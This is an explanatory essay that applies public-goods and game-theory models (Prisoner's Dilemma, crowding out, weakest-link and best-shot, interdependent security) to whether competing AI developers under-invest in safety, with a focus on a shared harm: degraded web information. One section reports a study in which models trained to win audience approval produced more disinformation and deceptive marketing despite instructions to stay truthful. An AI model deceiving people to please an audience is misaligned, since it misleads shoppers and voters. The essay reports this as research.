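# Do competing developers under-invest in safety when they share a harm? Public-goods and multistage game models

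## What does it mean for firms to share a harm, and what must a reader know to study it?

A shared harm is damage that one or more firms cause and that falls on all of them, and usually on outsiders as well. Economists study such harms with public-goods theory, which concerns benefits that reach people whether or not they have paid, and with game theory, which concerns choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both apply when several firms develop a risky technology at the same time. Each firm bears the full cost of its own safety investment (anything costly it does to lower the expected harm from its technology, including going slower), but much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. Economists have long asked whether firms in that position spend too little on safety, and in the past decade they and others have asked this about developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

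Suppose a handful of companies have AI systems that write text for the web, and some of that text is wrong. In *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, the journalist Kumari gives an example in which a website tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide with a chatbot's additions. Another AI system then retrieves all these pages to answer a shopper's question. The answer appears to have several sources but has only one, so an early mistake looks confirmed. The AI companies use this same web for training data and live searches, and people who have never bought anything from them read it too. The case is partly hypothetical. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated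 text in August 2026, but El Español's *La inteligencia artificial fagocita la diversidad de internet* (2026) reports no statistical evidence that AI is increasing errors.

A company that made its system more accurate would bear the cost of extra testing and a later release. The improvement would reduce only the errors that its own system adds to the web, and its rivals would benefit from the cleaner pages about as much as it did.

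### Who bears the damage

A firm's incentive to prevent a harm depends on how much of the harm it bears itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the standard reasoning on how a firm bears some of the harm from an unsafe product through its customers. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere, the maker's reputation suffers, and injured customers sue. If these mechanisms worked perfectly, the firm's loss would equal the harm, and the firm would have the full incentive to prevent it. In practice they work imperfectly, because few buyers can judge how safe a complex AI system is and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

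Other harm affects the whole industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms for which a single disaster would permanently end the profits of both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, by causing its equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, and making the public lose trust in every developer. The careless firm would suffer too, so it has some reason to take care, but it considers only its own lost profits, not its competitors'.

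A product can also harm outsiders, who neither make it nor buy it. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which would endanger pedestrians as well as the customers driving the cars. Their AI examples include biased software for assessing defendants before trial, which hurts the defendants rather than the court that bought it, and a general loss of trust in online sources, which is so diffuse that a court could not easily hold any one company liable. Without liability or regulation, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to prevent such harm.

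Most real cases are mixtures, including the unreliable web. We can describe the mixture with the private share, *s*, which is the fraction of the total harm that one firm bears itself. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two firms 100 and outsiders a combined 300. The total harm is 500, so each firm's private share is 0.2. Acting alone, a firm would spend at most 100 to prevent damage of 500. If a faulty product harmed no bystanders and its market worked perfectly, *s* would rise to 1.

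### Externalities, public goods and commons

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. Pollution is the usual negative example. A positive one is a beekeeper's bees pollinating the neighbour's orchard for free. Public goods are a special case of externality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, economists require that one person's use of such a good leave as much for everyone else, and that nobody can be excluded from using it. A streetlight qualifies, since whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A public bad is a nuisance that nobody can escape and that one person's exposure does not reduce for others.

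A commons is also open to all, but use depletes it. Fish stocks are the textbook example. It is debatable whether the web is a public good or a commons. Reading an accurate page leaves it intact for the next reader, so accurate information looks like a public good. Readers' trust is arguably closer to a commons, because every publisher relies on it and each misleading page depletes it a little. Technology can also change which category a good belongs to. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but broadcasters can now exclude people who do not pay, and publishers of reliable text can do the same with paywalls.

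Free-riding means spending less on a shared benefit because others' spending provides it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between cases where people must contribute to a common project and cases where they must refrain from doing damage. AI safety involves both, since a developer can pay for research that others will use and can also delay a release. The entry adds that the incentive problem is the same when everyone waits for someone else to pay, even though nobody then provides the good and so nobody can free-ride on it.

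### A game between two firms

The disaster described earlier would cost each firm 100. If a safety programme could prevent it for 150 and both firms paid, they would split the bill and each gain 100 − 75 = 25. A firm that paid alone would gain 100 − 150 = −50, while the other would gain the full 100 without paying. The numbers come from a two-person example in the encyclopedia's *Public Goods* entry, where the good is a radio station. In each cell below, Firm A's gain comes first, and zero means the disaster goes ahead.

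| | Firm B pays | Firm B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Firm A does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

In the table, if Firm B pays, Firm A gets 25 by paying and 100 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −50 by paying and 0 by holding back. A does better by not paying in both cases, and the same is true for B. Neither firm paying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both firms end with 0, although each would have had 25 if both had paid. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

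In a game with several stages, a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that no player would carry out. Suppose each firm promises to pay and threatens to start a price war, which would cost each of them 90, if the other alone holds back. A firm that held back would then get 100 − 90 = 10 instead of 25, so both pay, and neither gains by changing its plan alone. But a firm that had paid while its rival held back would already be at −50, and a price war would take it to −140. It would not start one, and its rival can work that out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see, which rules out empty threats. Here, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that neither firm pays.

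Other threats are believable, including one that firms can make if they play the game in the table every year with no known end. The table is then the stage game, the single round from which the longer game is built. Each firm can adopt the rule "I pay as long as we have both always paid, and otherwise I never pay again." A firm loses nothing extra by carrying out this threat, because not paying is the best reply to a rival that does not pay. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on the discount factor, written *δ*, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With *δ* = 0.9, a gain of 25 next year counts as 22.5 today, and 25 every year for ever, starting now, counts as 250. With *δ* = 0.5, the same stream counts as 50, which is less than the 100 a firm can get by not paying once.

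The game's horizon, meaning how long it lasts and whether the players know when it ends, also matters. If both firms know that year ten is the last, neither will pay for safety in year ten. Nothing that happens in year nine can then change year ten, so neither pays in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Askell and colleagues point out that much writing on AI races assumes a finishing line, whereas development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. They also note that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-off game, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

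A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players respond only to the current state of affairs and ignore how it came about. When the plain table is repeated, nothing carries over from one year to the next, so firms have no state to respond to. They also can't punish past behaviour, so they never pay. The concept is more useful in multistage games, where earlier choices can change what is at stake later. For example, the stock of unreliable text may have grown, or one firm may have pulled ahead. Using the concept assumes that firms respond to the size of that stock or lead but not to who created it. This assumption makes hard problems tractable, but it also rules out punishing past behaviour, which is one of the main routes to cooperation.

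Finally, a firm can punish a rival's conduct only if it notices that conduct. Observability means what a firm can see of its rivals' safety, speed and capability, how accurately and how soon. The table assumes perfect observability. Askell and colleagues call this a simplification in their own analysis, since it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop responsibly.

### From public spending to AI developers

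The modern theory of public goods began with Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), which analyzed goods that one person can consume without leaving less for others. Mancur Olson applied the idea to private groups, including industries, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common benefit unless something compels or separately rewards them. A small group may do better, because one member's share of the benefit can exceed the total cost of providing it. Even then, the group usually provides too little, and its largest member bears a disproportionately large share of the cost. Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) described a shared resource that its users ruin. In a later restatement for Econlib, also titled *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin limited the claim to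 an "unmanaged commons", where a selfish user first gains an advantage and considerate users then see that they are losing and give up their restraint.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, applied this line of thought to AI companies. They argued that customers, courts and regulators give AI developers the same kinds of reasons to be careful as other firms have, but weaker ones, and that a race weakens them further by making speed more valuable. They considered the objection that pharmaceutical companies also want to reach the market first, yet do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation and liability already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They acknowledge that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, which some research on markets disputes. It also treats companies as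 caring only about profit, which they call a kind of worst case and do not believe.

They also listed five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a larger gain when both firms pay (the 25), a smaller loss from paying alone (the −50), a smaller gain from exploiting the other firm (the 100), and a worse result when neither pays (the 0). The fifth is trust, the probability *p* that a firm assigns to the other's paying. Paying then brings 25*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average, and not paying brings 100*p*. The second amount is larger whatever *p* is, so with these numbers no amount of trust makes paying the better choice. Now suppose that a fine, or the loss of customers, takes 80 from a firm that holds back while the other pays. Its 100 falls to 20, and trust can now make paying the better choice, but only if *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

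The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The report cautiously states that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to do and what is best for society, but it does not estimate how large the mismatch is.

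### Less safety than what?

Saying that firms under-invest means comparing their safety with some other level, and writers use different ones. The efficient level is best for everyone affected, including outsiders. The industry optimum maximises the firms' joint profit and ignores outsiders. Whether the two differ depends on the price of the safety programme. At a price of 80, either firm would gain by paying for the programme alone, though each would rather the other paid. At 150, neither would pay alone, but the industry optimum includes the programme because it saves the firms 200 between them. At 300, even a perfectly united industry would turn it down, though it would still be efficient because it prevents damage of 500. At 600, the programme costs more than the damage it prevents, so firms that go without it are not under-investing.

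Cooperation among the firms can therefore fix the second case but does not help with the third. Joint profit is also not a good guide to the public interest in general. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which firms would jointly prefer to avoid but which mostly benefits their customers. In their own argument, they often compare a company's safety spending with what it would spend if it had no competitors.

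The choice of standard can determine whether firms appear to under-invest or over-invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so they over-invest if the industry optimum is the standard. The upstream provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates for others.

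The efficient level of safety is the one that matters for the public. The industry optimum shows only how far firms would move toward that level out of pure self-interest if they could bind one another to a common plan. The remaining question is how far the safety that rival firms choose separately falls below each level.

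## How far does safety fall short when firms choose once?

We can calculate both shortfalls with a simple running model. Suppose *n* firms each choose, once and at the same time, how much to invest in safety. Firm *i* chooses an amount *x*ᵢ and pays *c*·*x*ᵢ²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, as happens when a company fixes the easy faults first. Each unit reduces total expected harm by *b*, whichever firm provides it, and each firm bears the same private share *s* of that harm. The firms do not compete for customers and interact only once, so any shortfall comes from the shared harm alone.

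Firm *i* then gains *s*·*b*·(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *c*·*x*ᵢ²/2. One more unit of safety saves the firm *s*·*b* and costs it *c*·*x*ᵢ, and it stops buying when the two amounts are equal:

- Each firm acting alone chooses *x* = *s*·*b*/*c*.
- Firms that maximise their joint profit count the savings of all *n* firms, so each provides *n*·*s*·*b*/*c*.
- At the efficient level, which also counts the savings of outsiders, each firm provides *b*/*c*.

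With four firms and a private share of 0.1, outsiders bear 60% of the harm. The firms choose 10% of the efficient level of safety, and a perfect cartel would choose 40%. Suppose the expected harm is $1,000 million if nobody does anything, *b* is $10 million and *c* is $1 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and gains are relative to no safety at all.

| | Units per firm | Cost per firm | Harm left | Gain per firm | Gain to outsiders | Gain to everyone |
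|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate choices** | 1 | 0.5 | 960 | 3.5 | 24 | 38 |
| **Industry optimum** | 4 | 8 | 840 | 8 | 96 | 128 |
| **Efficient level** | 10 | 50 | 600 | −10 | 240 | 200 |

Safety falls short for two reasons. First, each firm ignores what its safety saves the other three, so it provides a quarter of the level that would be best for all four, or 1/*n* in general. Second, even a perfect cartel would ignore the 60% of the harm that falls on outsiders, so it would provide only *n*·*s* of the efficient level, which is 40% here.

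An enforceable agreement among the firms would raise each one's investment to 4 units and its gain from $3.5 million to $8 million, but the firms would not agree to invest more than that. Going from 4 units each to 10 would cost each firm a net $18 million, or $72 million in all, and leave it worse off than if nobody had invested in safety. Outsiders would gain $144 million from the same increase. They could in principle pay the firms to make it, but somebody would have to collect the money from millions of people who would each rather let others pay.

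The size of each gap depends on who bears the harm. If the four firms bore all of it, *s* would be 0.25, and they would choose 25% of the efficient level, while a cartel would choose the full efficient level. A monopolist with a private share of 0.1 would also choose only 10% of the efficient level, and it would have no other firm to make an agreement with. So the number of firms alone is a poor guide to the shortfall in safety.

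The 10% also depends on the shape of the cost curve. If the cost is *c*·*x*ᵏ/*k*, where a higher *k* means that costs climb more steeply, the firms choose a fraction *s*^(1/(*k* − 1)) of the efficient level. With *k* = 3 that is 32%, because steeply rising costs also hold down the efficient level. With *k* = 1.5 it is 1%. The shortfall in welfare is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in safety. In the table the firms provide 10% of the efficient safety but secure 19% of the possible gain (38 out of 200), because the first units of safety are the cheapest.

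### The Samuelson condition

The efficient level of safety in the model follows a general rule from Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper. A public good should be provided until the cost of one more unit equals the total value of that unit to everyone it reaches. In the example, one more unit of safety is worth $1 million to each of the four firms and $6 million to outsiders, or $10 million in total. The cost of one more unit reaches $10 million when a firm is providing ten. A firm deciding for itself compares the cost of one more unit with only its own $1 million benefit.

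According to *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture for economics students by Bergstrom (2002), Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen both worked out this condition before Samuelson, Bowen in 1943. Samuelson's paper drew economists' attention to a complication: what people would give up for a public good usually depends on how rich they are. In Bergstrom's example, Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. If the two end up with equal private consumption, the efficient amount of the public good takes 60% of their joint resources. That share rises if Claude gets more of the private consumption and falls if Dorothy does. The condition therefore has many solutions until somebody decides how to divide private consumption.

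The running model has only one solution because it measures every gain and loss in money and gives a dollar the same weight for everyone. This is reasonable for companies, since a dollar of avoided loss adds a dollar to profit, but less reasonable for outsiders. If we infer *b* from what people would pay to avoid the harm, *b* is smaller when the people at risk are poor, and so is the "efficient" level of safety. Bergstrom calls the assumption easy to work with but not very realistic.

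### When one firm's spending replaces another's

In the running model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals spend, because another unit of safety always removes the same *b* and the firm can always fund a unit worth buying. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) dropped both features in *On the private provision of public goods*. People in their model divide a fixed income between their own use and gifts to a public good, and they care about the total of everyone's gifts. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

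Suppose two AI laboratories each have a budget of 60 to divide between product development and safety research, and each wants to maximize its own development spending multiplied by the two labs' total safety spending. Each lab then does best by subtracting the other's safety spending from its own budget and spending half of the remainder on safety. Both spend 20, because (60 − 20)/2 = 20, for a total of 40. If they planned together, they would spend a total of 60. If one lab spent 10 more on safety, the other would cut its own safety spending by 5, an effect economists call crowding out.

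If 10 of budget moves from lab A to lab B, A has 50 and B has 70. A cuts its safety spending to 10 and B raises its own to 30. The total is still 40, and each lab still keeps 40 for development. This is the neutrality result for which the 1986 paper is best known. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, a geometrical exposition of the same model, states that the result holds only if nobody loses more than they were originally contributing, which in this example is 20. If 30 moves instead, A has 30 and spends nothing on safety, while B has 90 and spends 45. Total safety rises to 45 because A cannot cut its safety spending by enough to offset the transfer.

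The same reasoning applies to government spending. If a government taxes each lab 5 and spends the 10 on safety research, each lab cuts its own spending by 5 and the total stays at 40. Andreoni tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment (*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*) and found that crowding out was incomplete. He took the result as evidence that people get some private benefit from the act of contributing.

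Neutrality can also fail for reasons unrelated to motives. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the research that followed, stress that the transfer must be among contributors and leave all of them contributing. The result also requires a unit of safety to cost the same everywhere, so moving money to a lab that does safety research more cheaply would raise the total. Transfers from people who contribute nothing can benefit everyone. In the review's example, only one of three people contributes. If the other two each give that person $1, the contributor spends part of the $2 on the public good, and each donor gains if the extra amount is worth more than $1 to them. This condition is easier to meet when there are more non-contributors, and there are a great many when a shared harm reaches the general public.

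How well these models fit AI developers depends on what limits the developers' safety work. A lab with a fixed stock of chips, which must take computing time from products to do safety research, resembles the labs with a budget of 60. A company that can raise money for any project that pays for itself is closer to the running model. Such a company has no reason to cut back when a rival spends on safety, unless the rival's spending makes further safety work less useful.

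### Who contributes

Firms with equal stakes contribute equally, but stakes are rarely equal in real industries. In the running model, a firm's safety is proportional to its private share of the harm. If one firm bears 25% of the harm and the other three bear 5% each, the large firm provides 2.5 units of safety and the small ones provide half a unit each. The total is still 4 units, but it costs $3.5 million instead of $2 million, because the large firm buys expensive later units while the small firms pass up cheaper early ones.

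The burden becomes far more lopsided if each unit of safety costs a firm the same amount however many it buys. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this case with two people who maintain a system. The system's chance of working rises with their total effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each person has a target for the total, at which one more unit is worth exactly what it costs them. The person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost has the higher target and supplies all the effort, while the other does nothing because their own target is already met. The total is too low because the contributor ignores the other's benefit. The wrong person may also be doing the work, because the one who cares most about the system is not necessarily the one who can maintain it at the lowest cost.

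The 1986 model, in which people divide a fixed income, leads to a similarly lopsided pattern in large populations. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows, with only the richest still giving. Because many ordinary people do give to charity, he concluded that the model has little predictive power. It may predict the behaviour of companies better, since they have less reason to give for the pleasure of it, but the result applies to large economies rather than to an industry with a handful of developers.

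### Do more firms mean less safety?

Mancur Olson argued that larger groups do worse at providing a common benefit. In the running model, whether this is true depends on what happens to each firm's stake when another firm enters.

If a disaster would destroy the industry's profits, and total industry profit is fixed, new entrants split the same 40% of the harm into smaller shares. With four firms, each bears 10% and provides 1 unit of safety. With eight, each bears 5% and provides half a unit. Each firm's safety falls from 10% of the efficient level to 5%, which supports Olson, but total safety stays at 4 units, which does not. Unreliable text on the web differs because a company whose models learn from bad pages loses about as much with three rivals as with seven. Its stake in dollars stays the same, so it still provides 1 unit, and total safety grows with the number of firms. The harm to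 be prevented also grows, because more firms suffer it.

Total safety stays at 4 because the cost is quadratic. Spreading safety over more firms makes it cheaper, since each firm stays on the low part of its cost curve, and with a quadratic curve this saving exactly offsets each firm's smaller stake. On a steeper curve with *k* = 3, going from four firms to eight would raise total safety by 41%. On a flatter curve with *k* = 1.5, the same change would halve it. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found the same dividing line for groups lobbying against each other for a prize. When costs rise at least as steeply as a quadratic, larger groups are more effective, even if members must divide the prize among themselves. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, extended the result to ordinary public goods.

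Pecorino and Temimi also showed that Olson's argument about large groups can hold if taking part has a small fixed cost, such as hiring a safety team before it has fixed anything. In the running model, with the industry's share held at 40%, a firm's gain from its own safety work is 8/*n*² million dollars. That is $0.5 million with four firms and about $0.22 million with six. If a team costs $0.2 million to set up, six firms will each have one. A seventh firm would reduce the gain to $0.16 million, so no firm would set up a team and safety would drop from 4 units to zero. More generally, they found that fixed costs stop large groups from providing a good if it is sufficiently rival, meaning that one member's benefit comes largely at the expense of another's.

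Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, thought many of their fellow sociologists were wrong about large groups. They argued that if a good costs about the same however many people share it, a larger group is more likely to contain a few members with enough interest and money to provide it. Their argument applies better to inventing a method for detecting deception in a model, which costs the same whether five companies use it or fifty, than to checking every company's products, which costs more with each additional company. Sandler (2015), in *Collective action*, a retrospective on Olson's book, lists participation costs, rivalry and how individual efforts combine among the conditions that determine whether Olson's claims hold.

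### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The analysis so far has assumed that efforts add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often don't. Varian explains the alternatives with a city under siege. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the builders' total work, efforts add up. If each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy attacks the lowest, only the smallest effort counts, which is the weakest-link case. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest may matter, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot case.

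AI developers face something like each of these. Information pollution is close to a sum, since the errors on the web are the total of what all the systems have put there. The theft and release of a dangerous model is closer to a weakest link. If several companies hold models that could help someone build a weapon, and thieves target the company with the worst security, better protection at the others achieves nothing. A published safety technique is a best shot, because once one company has released a good method, the others can use it and don't need a second-best method of their own.

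The table applies each rule to the four firms, using the same *b*, *c* and *s* as before. In the weakest-link case, *b* is the harm removed when all four firms raise their safety by one unit. In the best-shot case, it is the harm removed when the highest effort rises by one unit.

| How efforts combine | Example | Separate choices | Industry optimum | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | Errors on the web | 1 unit each | 4 each | 10 each |
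| **Weakest link** | A stolen dangerous model | Any common level from 0 to 1 | 1 each | 2.5 each |
| **Best shot** | A published technique | 1 unit from one firm, 0 from the rest | 4 from one firm | 10 from one firm |

Under the weakest link, no firm wants to exceed the lowest level among the others, because the extra spending would add no safety. If that level is no higher than *s*·*b*/*c*, no firm wants to fall below it either, because that would lower everyone's safety, including its own. Firms therefore cannot free-ride, and any common level from zero up to *s*·*b*/*c* is an equilibrium. The highest of these is also the industry optimum, because a cartel counts four firms' savings from each step but also pays for four firms to take it, so the factor of four cancels. Varian proves the equivalent result for any number of identical people. His model has no outsiders, so what he calls the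 social optimum corresponds to the industry optimum here.

If the firms settle on the best equilibrium, this removes the gap between them but leaves the gap with outsiders unchanged. One unit is still only 40% of the efficient 2.5. Firms could also get stuck at zero, each correctly believing that its own security is pointless while the others have none. Varian thinks the best equilibrium is likely because everyone prefers it to the others. He also credits Hirshleifer with the argument that it is the only equilibrium if two people act in turn and the second can see what the first has done. The first then knows that the second will match any effort up to the level that suits them both. Acting in turn does not help when efforts add up, because the first mover may do nothing and leave the work to the second. Total effort is the same as or lower than if they had moved together.

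Differences between firms reduce safety more under the weakest link than under the sum. If three firms have a private share of 0.12 and one has 0.04, the industry still bears 40% of the harm and its optimum is still one unit each. But the firm with the small stake will not go beyond 0.4 units, and the others have no reason to exceed that. Varian adds that when the cost of effort varies between people, a larger group tends to be less reliable because it is more likely to include someone whose cost of effort is very high. A newly founded AI company with little to lose would be such a member. The weakest-link rule suits thieves who seek out the worst-protected company. If they try companies at random, each company's security reduces the total risk on its own, and the case moves back towards the sum.

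In the best-shot case, one firm pays for a unit of research and gains $0.5 million after its costs. The other three gain $1 million each without paying, so every firm would rather let another pay. The model does not determine which firm pays, and in practice all four may wait for another to do it. The only contributor can be a firm with a modest stake. If a firm with a private share of at least 0.05 is already doing the research, a firm with a share of 0.1 will not step in, even though it would have done more research itself.

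Hirshleifer concluded that under-provision is considerably milder under the weakest link than under the sum, and worse under the best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in experiments behaved accordingly. In the running model, under-provision is also milder under the weakest link. But the best shot gives the same 10% and 40% as the sum, and any further loss comes from firms waiting for one another or from the wrong firm doing the work. Varian also finds the same outcome for the sum and the best shot.

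### When a rival's carelessness makes care less worthwhile

A company may also have some control over its own risk but none over the risk that reaches it from others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with the example of bombs in airline luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta and was transferred between planes twice.

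In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane worth 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a bomb in a bag transferred from it will destroy the plane. Screening costs 185. The table shows each airline's expected costs, with Airline A's first.

| | Airline B screens | Airline B does not screen |
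|---|---|---|
| **Airline A screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline A does not screen** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

A saves 15 by screening if B also screens but loses 5 if B does not, because a plane can be destroyed only once. Screening costs A 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200 if B screens. If B does not, there is a 10% chance that B's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway, so the value of A's screening falls to 180. Both airlines screening and neither screening are therefore equilibria, although each airline's expected costs are 95 lower when both screen.

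The airlines' problem depends on the price of screening. Below 180, each would screen whatever the other did. Between 180 and 200, each will screen only if it expects the other to, so they need assurance. Between 200 and 280, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 280, screening costs more than it is worth to the two airlines combined. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, studied how firms can escape the worse outcome when there are two equilibria, and characterised the smallest group of firms whose change of policy would lead all the others to follow. In the two-airline example, that group is a single airline.

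Adding careless airlines makes little difference to the value of screening. A dangerous bag goes to only one airline, so screening is still worth about 181 to an airline that screens alone, however many others there are. The value of protection falls much more in computer networks, because a virus that enters through one machine can infect every other. With the same probabilities, protecting one computer is worth 180 if there is one other unprotected machine, about 77 if there are nine, and about 1 if there are 49. The value approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Vaccination works the other way round, because the more people are vaccinated, the less reason anyone else has to get the vaccine.

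Like the virus, a disaster that ended the AI industry would reach every developer wherever it began. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, assumes that each developer has its own chance of causing a disaster and that one disaster harms them all. If a rival's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 50%, the money a firm spends on its own safety protects only five-ninths as much expected profit, because a disaster caused by the rival is more likely to destroy that profit anyway. A firm that expects its rivals to be careless would therefore have less reason to spend on safety.

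This holds only if the firm pays for safety whether or not the disaster happens. *Safety and performance with competing managers* also has an example in which safety means giving up profit. Two firms can each earn 1 by acting safely, or take a risk that triples their own payoff but adds an independent 50% chance that both end up with nothing. If the rival is safe, the risky firm expects 1.5 instead of 1. If the rival also takes the risk, it expects 0.75 instead of 0.5. Taking the risk pays one and a half times as much in both cases, because a disaster caused by the rival would wipe out the firm's profit whether or not it had acted safely. Both firms therefore take the risk and expect 0.75 each, when they could have had 1. Assuring each firm that the other will act safely would be enough for the airlines, but here both firms would still take the risk.

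## Is a degraded information environment a harm that developers share?

Information pollution works as a loop. AI models produce text and images, some of which end up on the web, where people and later models learn from them. People who can ask a model also have less reason to write for one another. Different people bear the loss at each step, so a developer's private share of it also changes.

### Writing to win an audience

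The loop starts with a company deciding how truthful to make its model. Some of its customers would rather have persuasion than accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training for persuasion affects truthfulness. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social-media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 readers with different personas, all simulated by a third model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the readers' reasons.

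Harmful content became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the instructions required the models to stay truthful. The largest rise was in Qwen's social-media posts, where the share containing disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%, while readers preferred the trained model's posts to the original's 57.5% of the time. Most changes were much smaller. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%, and disinformation in its social-media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although readers preferred those posts too. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these two figures come from different training methods. Human participants also found the trained Llama's pitches more persuasive, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

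This is evidence about the incentive to please an audience more than about rivalry between AI companies, since a monopolist could train its model on the same feedback. The damage falls mainly on misled shoppers and voters. El and Zou note that organisations using such systems may face consequences only if a court finds them liable, and the developer of the underlying model is one step further removed from that liability.

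### Clutter on the web

AI text is spreading across the web faster than it did two years ago. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that a quarter of pages now contain some, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The paper also cites a finding by the firm Graphite that the AI share of newly published English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true, because a steady flow of new AI pages still raises the AI share of all pages.

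AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia's. Readers who keep to well-known sites see less of it. These figures include human writing revised with AI, and they do not measure errors in the text.

Volume alone may do harm, however. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, treat AI content as congestion. In their model, a consumer who buys something of quality *q* at price *p* gains

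*θ*·*q* − *p* − *β*·ln(1 + *η*·*D*)

where *θ* is how much this consumer values quality, *D* is the volume of AI content on the market, *β* is how much clutter bothers consumers and *η* sets the scale. Every consumer pays the last term, including one who buys only human work, so the clutter is a public bad in the strict sense.

Because of the logarithm, each added unit of AI content does less harm than the one before. With *β* and *η* both equal to 1, the first unit does 0.69 of harm to each consumer and the tenth does about 0.10. A company that withdrew one unit from a market with ten would therefore prevent only about a seventh of the harm it would prevent if that unit were the only one. As with the airlines, a firm has less reason to be careful when other firms are careless.

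Whether AI still benefits people overall depends on *β*, because cheaper AI lowers prices but adds clutter. At *β* = 0.5, total welfare keeps rising as AI content spreads. At somewhat higher values it rises and then falls, and from 2.5 upwards it drops sharply. Zhang and Zhang set up their simulation so that some but not all human creators survive, so their results are more illustrations than forecasts. The penalty depends only on volume, so a more accurate AI system would not reduce it. Consumers bear the penalty directly, while sellers of AI content lose only when the penalty drives customers away.

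### Models that learn from other models

AI-generated text also ends up in developers' training data. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. A model's output tends to omit rare material, so each generation learns from a narrower sample than the last.

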